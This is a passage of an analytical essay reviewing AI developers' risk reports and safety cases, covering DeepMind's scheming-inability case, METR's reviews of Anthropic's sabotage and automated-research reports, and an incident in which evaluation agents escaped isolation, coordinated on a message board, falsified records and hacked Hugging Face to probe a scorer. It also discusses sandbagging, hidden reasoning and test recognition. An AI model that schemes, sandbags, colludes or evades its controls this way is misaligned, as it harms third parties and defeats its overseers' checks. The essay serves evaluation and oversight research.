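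DeepMind's score changed because DeepMind counted attempts differently. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten independent tries. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, because it reasoned that developers could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave its models one attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

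The choice between scoring the best of ten attempts and scoring a single attempt depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, so the best of ten is a fair measure. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is right, and might have to spend weeks on each. For that user, a single attempt is a more accurate measure.

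Stein-Perlman's own conclusion about elicitation also goes further than his evidence supports. He claims that models' reported capabilities are, overall, substantially weaker than their true ones, but he admits that his examples are cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic study. Poor elicitation does lower scores, so he is probably right about the direction of the error, but three chosen examples can't show how large it usually is.

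### Comparing the reports with a checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) soon reviewed the same three families of reports more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They applied STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a test, to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM's first version covers written tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives.

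For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately, and then all three settled any differences. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's highest score on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

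Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, so the developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. None of the reports met the other seven. None gave an example test question, so readers can hardly judge the first premise, that the test measures the right skill. None fully described the elicitation, on which the second premise depends. None stated concretely what results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, so readers had nothing to check the third and fourth premises against.

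Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can change what a score appears to mean. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores look like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test in which they had to find every correct answer instead of choosing one.

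OpenAI had also used the easier version of that test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, suggesting that o3 had gained no skill in virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a developer that relies on a new model being no better than the last one needs a test on which a better model could score higher.

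The checklist measures how much a developer discloses, so a developer could meet every criterion and still argue badly. Reed and colleagues chose three reports written before STREAM existed. These were among the most detailed available, so the counts probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed at the time.

### Anthropic's case on automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report under a new version of its safety policy. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. One section concerned models that could automate research and development. Anthropic worries that such models could upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI research until nobody could manage the results.

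Anthropic believed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It considered this enough to treat the risk as low for the time being, and rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low". It offered five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | The model solved 21.24 on average | Nothing definite, because the report gives no threshold for this test |
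| A first set of internal AI research tasks | At or close to saturation on most tasks | Nothing, because the tasks are too easy |
| A second set of internal AI research tasks | 0.613, against a threshold of 0.6 | Nothing, because the score is above the threshold |
| A survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the survey's threshold | At most, a probability above 50% |
| Tracking how fast models improve | Steady progress, with "low confidence" | A large acceleration, but only weakly |

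The third row is the only one with a numerical test threshold, and the model had crossed it. A score below 0.6 would have shown that Opus 4.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that it was equivalent, so Anthropic was entitled to look for other evidence. But Anthropic could no longer make the usual argument from a low test score, so its conclusion rested mainly on the survey.

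METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk was indeed very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR reviewed the section with access to the survey's questions and some other unpublished material, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

### What the sixteen answers could show

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 49% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million.

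The difference matters for a claim of very low risk. Suppose that a model able to replace entry-level researchers would lead to a catastrophe one time in 100. If there is a 49% chance that Opus 4.6 is such a model, the risk is about 1 in 200. If the chance is below 1%, the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The survey could not distinguish these cases, and would not have done so even with a thousand respondents.

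Anthropic's best defence is that it asked about a less demanding capability than the one that matters. A model that can replace a junior researcher is still far from being able to replace a whole laboratory, so even a 49% chance of the first might leave the second very unlikely. That difference is a real margin of safety, but Anthropic didn't estimate it, and the survey offers no evidence of its size. Staff did mention weaknesses that would keep the model from doing even the junior job, such as failing to manage week-long, ambiguous tasks alone.

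The result also depended on follow-up after the survey. Five of the sixteen participants first chose an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly re-answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". So fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and one had given no usable answer.

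Anthropic asked people what they had meant only if their answers implied more risk. Asking was reasonable, but Anthropic could have asked everyone. If a fifth of all respondents misunderstood the question, that would include about two of the eleven who first said "unlikely", and nobody checked whether those two would have changed their answers in the other direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure in them, and treated the issue as minor.

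The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the next level up in Anthropic's scale of safeguards, and its first line said that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

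METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because its own controlled trials had shown that survey answers are a poor measure of AI's effect on developers' work. Another survey result supports that doubt: staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs explain some of the spread, but a range that wide suggests that some of them were guessing.

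METR made several suggestions for future surveys:

- Offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.
- Ask more people, and report how long each of them had used the model and with what access.
- Use neutral wording.

The first is the most important, because it would make it possible for a survey to support a claim of very low risk. The claim could still be wrong, because few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, and sixteen colleagues who use the same model at the same company may make the same mistakes. Even if all sixteen gave the same answer, the rule of three implies that nearly a fifth of all staff could disagree. Surveying more staff would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't correct shared mistakes. METR therefore also recommended measures that don't depend on opinion, such as tracking how efficient AI algorithms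 become over time and how much companies spend on each input to AI research.

### Two gaps that no survey could fill

Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would have left two steps of Anthropic's argument unsupported. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all other research because, it said, that is the field it understands best. This assumes that models will automate AI research before they automate other fields, such as weapons research. METR thinks the assumption is probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

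The other, larger gap is that Anthropic argued from the absence of *full* automation, but METR points out that partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up greatly.

Anthropic's own report supports METR here. Near the end of the same section, Anthropic says that the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams should trigger stronger precautions across the industry. It then concludes from its analysis that its models don't have this capability. But the analysis was almost entirely about full automation. Only the tracking of progress dealt directly with acceleration, and Anthropic had low confidence in that.

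### METR's three scores

METR scores each major claim in a report on three questions:

- **Adequacy of information.** Did the developer explain the evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up?
- **Analytical rigor.** Does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer represent the strength of its evidence accurately?
- **Agreement with claim.** Does METR believe that evidence, from the report or from elsewhere, strongly supports the claim?

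For the first two, the grades are "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" and "critical issue(s)". A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. A critical issue makes METR disagree significantly with that conclusion. METR graded Anthropic's claims as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
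| This is enough to consider the risk low for the time being. | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this model or a weaker Anthropic one is very low. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

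The second claim is the warrant that links the first to the third. METR agreed with the finding and the conclusion but was uncertain about the warrant. This position is coherent only because METR had separate reasons for accepting the conclusion.

Its outside evidence was mainly METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against full automation, since some of the model's many users would probably have noticed and said so. It is weaker evidence against a partial speed-up, which a company could easily keep to itself.

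This evidence also arrived after Anthropic had released the model. It could give METR good reason to agree in the spring, but it could not have justified a decision Anthropic made in February. A developer that relied on such evidence would have to release each model before learning whether the release was safe.

A weakness of METR's scale is that an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the report's conclusion, so outside evidence can improve the report's grade for rigor. METR says that without such evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had fallen short. METR would then have graded the same flaw in reasoning more harshly only because it knew less about the model. METR's statement that the evidence was inadequate is therefore a better guide to whether the conclusion follows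 from Anthropic's evidence than the absence of critical issues.

The "sufficient" grades for information also need care, because the grades in the table come from the updated version of METR's review and describe the report METR expected to see. In the original version, METR found a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR also had a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question. It dropped both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them. METR recommends reading the original version of its review.

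### Thresholds in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. Anthropic's report states its thresholds in more detail than the February report did, and on research it addresses one of METR's main objections.

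Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the research threshold as automation doubling the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. This threshold covers partial automation, which the February argument had mostly ignored. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

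AI's effect on the pace of research is hard to measure. Anthropic's clearest tests are saturated, and its index of general capability has wide error bars. If AI had made research only 10% faster, a rough measurement would be enough to show that the pace had not doubled, but the closer the true speedup is to a doubling, the more precise the measurement has to be.

Anthropic also has a new internal test, CoBench, which asks models to find the root causes of problems its staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Its best model so far, an internal model it calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. These figures show both the threshold and how far the model is from it, which is a clear improvement on "under 50%". A reader can still ask why 85% is the right threshold, and whether diagnosing old problems is a good stand-in for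 choosing and carrying out new research.

The threshold for replacing people had also risen. In February the survey asked about replacing one entry-level researcher. In August Anthropic claimed that its models could not replace its entire research staff, and according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers said the models could potentially replace junior employees within several months. The newer claim is closer to the danger Anthropic describes, but it leaves the company less margin before reaching that danger.

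Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports Anthropic as saying that its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have made it hard to claim that the models were below the threshold.

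The new wording may be justified, since a weapons programme that lacks an essential expert gains more from a substitute than from general help. Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering it alone. He also argues that developers should need much stronger reasons than they do now to relax a rule when a model is about to cross it. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the wording because of its models' results. But a developer that moves a threshold at about the time its models reach it should publish the result under both versions and defend the change separately.

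For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's February assessment of Opus 4.6 relied on safeguards, mainly filters that block dangerous requests, rather than on a claim that the model lacked the relevant skills. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible", then revised that rating to "low" in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters had not covered the platforms on which outside contractors rate and test its models, and about 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic reviewed the traffic and found no clearly concerning misuse. It had judged the risk acceptable without considering the platforms, so the error was in the fourth premise, and better test scores would not have revealed it.

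Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Keeping it internal limits who can misuse it, but it also means the public won't spend months using it and reporting what it can do, which is the kind of evidence that persuaded METR about Opus 4.6. The case that Model 2 can't automate research will therefore depend much more on tests and surveys inside the company.

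## Reviewing a complete AI safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a full argument from test results to the conclusion that the risk was low. Six outside reviewers later spent three months, part-time, looking for flaws in it. They describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

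### DeepMind's argument

The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It would be very hard to show that a model has no such aims. DeepMind argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to do serious damage:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with unintended aims) would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
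2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The first premise implies that if the model could cause severe harm, it would have both abilities. The second implies that it doesn't have both, so it can't cause severe harm. A critic therefore has to show that one of the premises is false or poorly supported.

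DeepMind also has less to show, because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose the tests make it 90% likely that the model lacks stealth and 90% likely that it lacks awareness, and that the two are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. If the first premise is wrong and either ability alone is enough to cause severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the same test results make that only 81% likely.

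To support the first premise, DeepMind cited expert consensus about situational awareness and, for stealth, compared AI models with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. For the second premise, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

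### What DeepMind claimed for the case

DeepMind wrote that the case applied to deployment inside the company and to the model's immediate successors over about four months. It said to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

It also listed defeaters of its own. A model might work faster than people can check, or have some other superhuman skill that makes stealth unnecessary. Companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees, perhaps to save money. The tests might be too hard or too specific for failure to mean much, or DeepMind might not have got the model's best performance. DeepMind considered these doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

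Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had published it as research. The public description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The purpose of the case affects how complete it needed to be, though a false premise would be a problem for either purpose.

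### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases. It is meant to give confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. It uses a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence, which is separate from Johnson's diagrams of accident reports despite having the same initials.

The reviewers first read the case independently, so that nobody's early opinion would influence the others. They then worked on four things:

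- **Scope.** They asked what system the claim covers, where people will use it, for how long the claim should hold, and what decision it is meant to support.
- **Defeaters.** Two reviewers went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work.
- **Weight of evidence.** They judged the likelihood ratio for each claim, but thought numbers would be too subjective and graded the support in words.
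- **Counter-cases.** They built organised arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

A counter-case lets reviewers combine doubts that might look minor in a list. The reviewers wrote three, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product alone. The third includes the point that developers keep updating models, so results for one version may not apply to the next. None was meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would do harm.

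Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so their favourable verdict on the method is partly his verdict on his own work. The reviewers also report that many of the main doubts were already evident in their first, unstructured reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. So six knowledgeable people reading separately found much of what the full procedure later documented. The procedure also dropped some good points from that first reading, such as the possibility that a model has an ability only partially.

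### "Severe harm" without a threshold

DeepMind's safety case doesn't define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm from "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and wrote that society, not DeepMind, should decide exactly which harms are severe. Even if society is the right judge, a reader can't test whether a model is incapable of severe harm without knowing which harms count.

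The reviewers therefore supplied a threshold, drawing on a New York law and British government guidance. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The scope of the conclusion is just as unclear. DeepMind's reasoning is about harm through scheming, but its conclusion is that the model could not cause severe harm at all. If "severe harm" has the narrower meaning in the first premise and the wider one in the conclusion, the argument is invalid. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it chose the wider wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Using the wider meaning throughout makes the argument valid, but the first premise becomes much harder to defend because it must also hold for accidents, which require neither stealth nor awareness.

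"Internal deployment" is also ambiguous. It could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services for billions of people. Evidence that is good enough for a small research group may not be enough for a company of that size.

### Thin support for the first premise

DeepMind cited two papers to support its claim that situational awareness is necessary for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found that one supports the claim that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, without specifying how much. The other also describes ways for AI to go wrong that need no awareness. Even if researchers agree that awareness matters, it doesn't follow that they agree "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

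The premise about stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram gives the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal modelling in the paper, only a short paragraph. They call the comparison with employees an intuitive analogy. It needs three further warrants:

- Ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by employees.
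- Companies will oversee AI models at least as closely as they oversee people.
- AI models resemble people in the ways that make oversight work.

The first is a historical claim, so a counterexample could refute it. DeepMind's own list of defeaters casts doubt on the second and third, and the safety case doesn't address those defeaters.

The reviewers also argued that either ability alone might be enough. People might give a model the information it would otherwise need awareness to find, or a model without stealth might do harm openly because people supported what it was doing. The first is a good objection. In the second, people knowingly help a model cause harm, so it counts against the wider version of the premise but not against a claim about scheming. The reviewers list both under "logical validity", though they are doubts about whether a premise is true.

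### What the tests support

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth or the tested kinds of awareness on DeepMind's tasks. The safety case depends on the model lacking these abilities in deployment, and the reviewers judged that the tests supported that claim only weakly.

One reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each distinct result doubled the odds that the model lacked awareness, three results would multiply those odds by 8. Treating all eleven tests as independent would multiply them by about 2,000.

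Another reason is that a model might understand its situation but still fail because it uses its tools badly. DeepMind also tested mainly the model by itself, but employees may use it with extra tools and a memory that lasts between sessions, which could give it abilities it lacks alone.

The stealth tests were more varied, but the reviewers thought only two of the five gave meaningful support. They are inconsistent about two others, treating them as barely informative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but found its outputs "were not directly useful". This is odd, because the review's main findings about the tests come from that exercise.

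The reviewers also argue that no test of outward behaviour could be enough. They write that safety engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. This is a strong objection to a claim about how often a system fails. It is a weaker objection to a claim about what a system cannot do, because an inability can take far fewer trials to establish, as when an examiner finds that a candidate can't read Greek.

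A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would then do little to distinguish a model without the ability from one hiding it. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reviewers asked for "proof" that the model had not sandbagged, which is too much to ask of any developer. DeepMind could reasonably have provided evidence, for example by training a copy of the model to do well at similar tasks and checking whether the copy's scores stayed low.

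### The reviewers' counterexamples

To challenge the claim about human oversight, the reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. They describe two as especially clear. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers give an estimate of $2 billion or more for losses in the UK alone.

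Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is not a counterexample by their definition. CrowdStrike's outage is a counterexample if the loss estimate is roughly right. DeepMind could reply that even $2 billion in losses does not "significantly harm humanity", but it would then have to decide how much harm is significant, which it left to society.

Both incidents were accidents, but this doesn't matter for the claim as DeepMind worded it, because CrowdStrike's employees worked under ordinary oversight and caused severe harm. The claim is false if the threshold for severe harm is $1 billion.

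Accidents are weaker evidence about the narrower claim that a *scheming* model would need exceptional stealth. They show that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, so a saboteur might not need to hide very much. But companies make so many changes that a few harmful ones will get through by chance, whereas a schemer would have to find one on purpose and avoid suspicion beforehand. To estimate how much skill that takes, the reviewers would need to know how often ordinary checks stop deliberate sabotage, which they can't learn from two accidents.

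The reviewers' third example supports their case best, but they mention it only in an appendix and argue for it least. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader deliberately concealed unauthorised positions under ordinary oversight. The loss was far above $1 billion. DeepMind could answer that the trader was unusually good at concealment and therefore fits its premise. The reviewers state that he didn't need top human-level stealth, but they offer no evidence about his skill.

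### Was the review fair?

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. Repeating those ten is still useful because DeepMind had neither answered them nor estimated the remaining risk. An acknowledged defeater still counts against the conclusion, so a reader who accepts DeepMind's caveats should be less sure of that conclusion than "could not" implies. DeepMind's abstract uses the more cautious phrase "almost certainly incapable".

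The reviewers judged the case as if a deployment decision depended on it, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias in favour of its own product, but it gives reviewers a reason to count every gap as a fault. Some of their complaints, such as the missing list of hazards and the lack of evidence about DeepMind's safety culture, matter only if the case was meant to justify deployment by itself. Their doubts about the first premise apply even if the paper was purely research.

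The review also appeared almost a year after the safety case, which DeepMind expected to hold for four months. The review can help people write better cases, but it came too late to influence any decision based on this one. Even a three-month review that began on the day the safety case was published would have left only one month to use its findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

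METR has reviewed two similar arguments by Anthropic about sabotage, with access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic defines sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible.

Anthropic (2025) called its document a risk report because it described the risk as found, while "safety case" might imply that the risk met a level fixed in advance. This avoids a claim Anthropic couldn't support, but it leaves readers without an acceptance criterion. METR didn't quantify "very low" in its reviews either. Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not yet depend on the report, which was a trial run for later models.

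Anthropic's argument is cumulative, unlike DeepMind's. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It did not consider these general claims sufficient on their own, so it also examined nine routes to catastrophe and argued that each added little risk.

If one claim in a cumulative argument is weak, the conclusion becomes less certain but isn't overturned, and it can be hard to tell how much certainty is lost. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a related complaint, that Anthropic should state which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence proved wrong.

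METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. The weakest step was from the second claim to the third. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding dangerous motives, because it couldn't carry out the strategy needed to hide them. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for the model to do by instinct. If so, evidence that the model fails at complex tasks doesn't show that it would fail at these.

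METR also found a doubtful premise that no reader of the published report could have detected. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to omit harmful reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

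### Opus 4.6 and the search for hidden goals

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with four general claims and eight routes to catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found more of the reasoning weak than it had in the first report.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Weak step |
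|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. | Mostly agree | Anthropic considered mainly one stage of training, and such goals could arise in others. |
| Its assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree | No significant issue |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain | The model may recognise the tests as artificial. |
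| Its limits at hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult. | Agree | Little evidence puts an upper limit on its abilities. |

The second claim is that a search found nothing, and the third gives the reason to find that reassuring. A clean result shows little unless the search would probably have found the problem. METR accepted the search result but was uncertain about the third claim, so the assessment supported the overall conclusion less than Anthropic suggested. METR thought this weakened the argument about three of the eight routes.

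Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in minor ways that the assessment had not caught, which gave METR some evidence that the assessment might have missed other behaviour too. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and procedures for detecting cheating, so the counts are hard to compare. METR's list of misbehaviour also includes an example from Anthropic's own published tests, which can't count as something Anthropic missed.

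For the fourth claim, Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey it had also used in its argument about automated research. METR recommended more rigorous tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

As in its review of the argument about automated research, METR gave some weight to the model's several weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is poor evidence about hidden goals, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no incidents in its first few weeks.

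Comparing the two reports also showed that the 2026 report had left out a condition. In 2025 Anthropic had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the condition no longer held.

### How Anthropic answered

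Anthropic responded to the first review while both documents were still drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with METR and with a separate internal review, and that more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements. They also reported that the reviews had supported changes to Anthropic's training intended to make its models' written reasoning more faithful.

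In 2026 METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers led METR to drop or downgrade an issue. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

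Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March 2026. In response, METR removed two significant and six minor issues, including its objection that Anthropic had considered mainly one stage of training. None of these concerned whether the model could recognise a test, the central question in METR's main disagreement. In its review of the revised report, METR (2026) still agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk and still found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

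## Investigating an AI incident when AI produced the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic concerned harm that a model might do. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) caused actual harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

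According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

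The investigators' main evidence was the agents' own records. The agents had falsified some of these, and the full set was so large that the investigators needed other AI agents to read it.

### Rival accounts of the motive

Early accounts said that the agents were trying to get the answers to a benchmark. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described a hack to steal them. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and quoted OpenAI's statement that they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

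On 26 August, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marks the test) rather than by stealing answer keys.

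The difference affects what a developer should do next. If the agents were trying to get answers, OpenAI could block their access to them. Blocking access would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to make its cheating look honest.

The agents' searches on Hugging Face hardly distinguish the two motives. They looked for records of earlier test runs, which might contain a solution but might also show how the scorer works. It is more useful to know that, within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed this was not enough because the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass. But an agent with this mistaken belief had little use for an answer key and a strong reason to learn about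 the scorer.

Many agents also had tasks with no solution to steal. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but most agents on the board probably could not have found a working solution anywhere.

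### The count behind "primarily"

For a more direct measure, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It tagged every motive each of the 100 had expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
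| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expressed both of the first two motives, so these counts can't show which was stronger. The AI agent then labeled each transcript with one primary motive, which was the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

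The two motives would be equally common if 15 of the 60 agents labelled as interested in the scorer, a quarter of them, had been looking for solutions instead. An unchecked classifier could make that many errors in one direction, but the opposite error is just as plausible, since an agent could seek other agents' records to study the scorer.

The sample is also weak because these 100 agents joined an attack that others had started. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, which sounds more like a search for a solution. An agent that had assigned work to many others hoped to find clues about the scorer and a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs it had to break into. It seemed to lose interest when nobody could find that connection.

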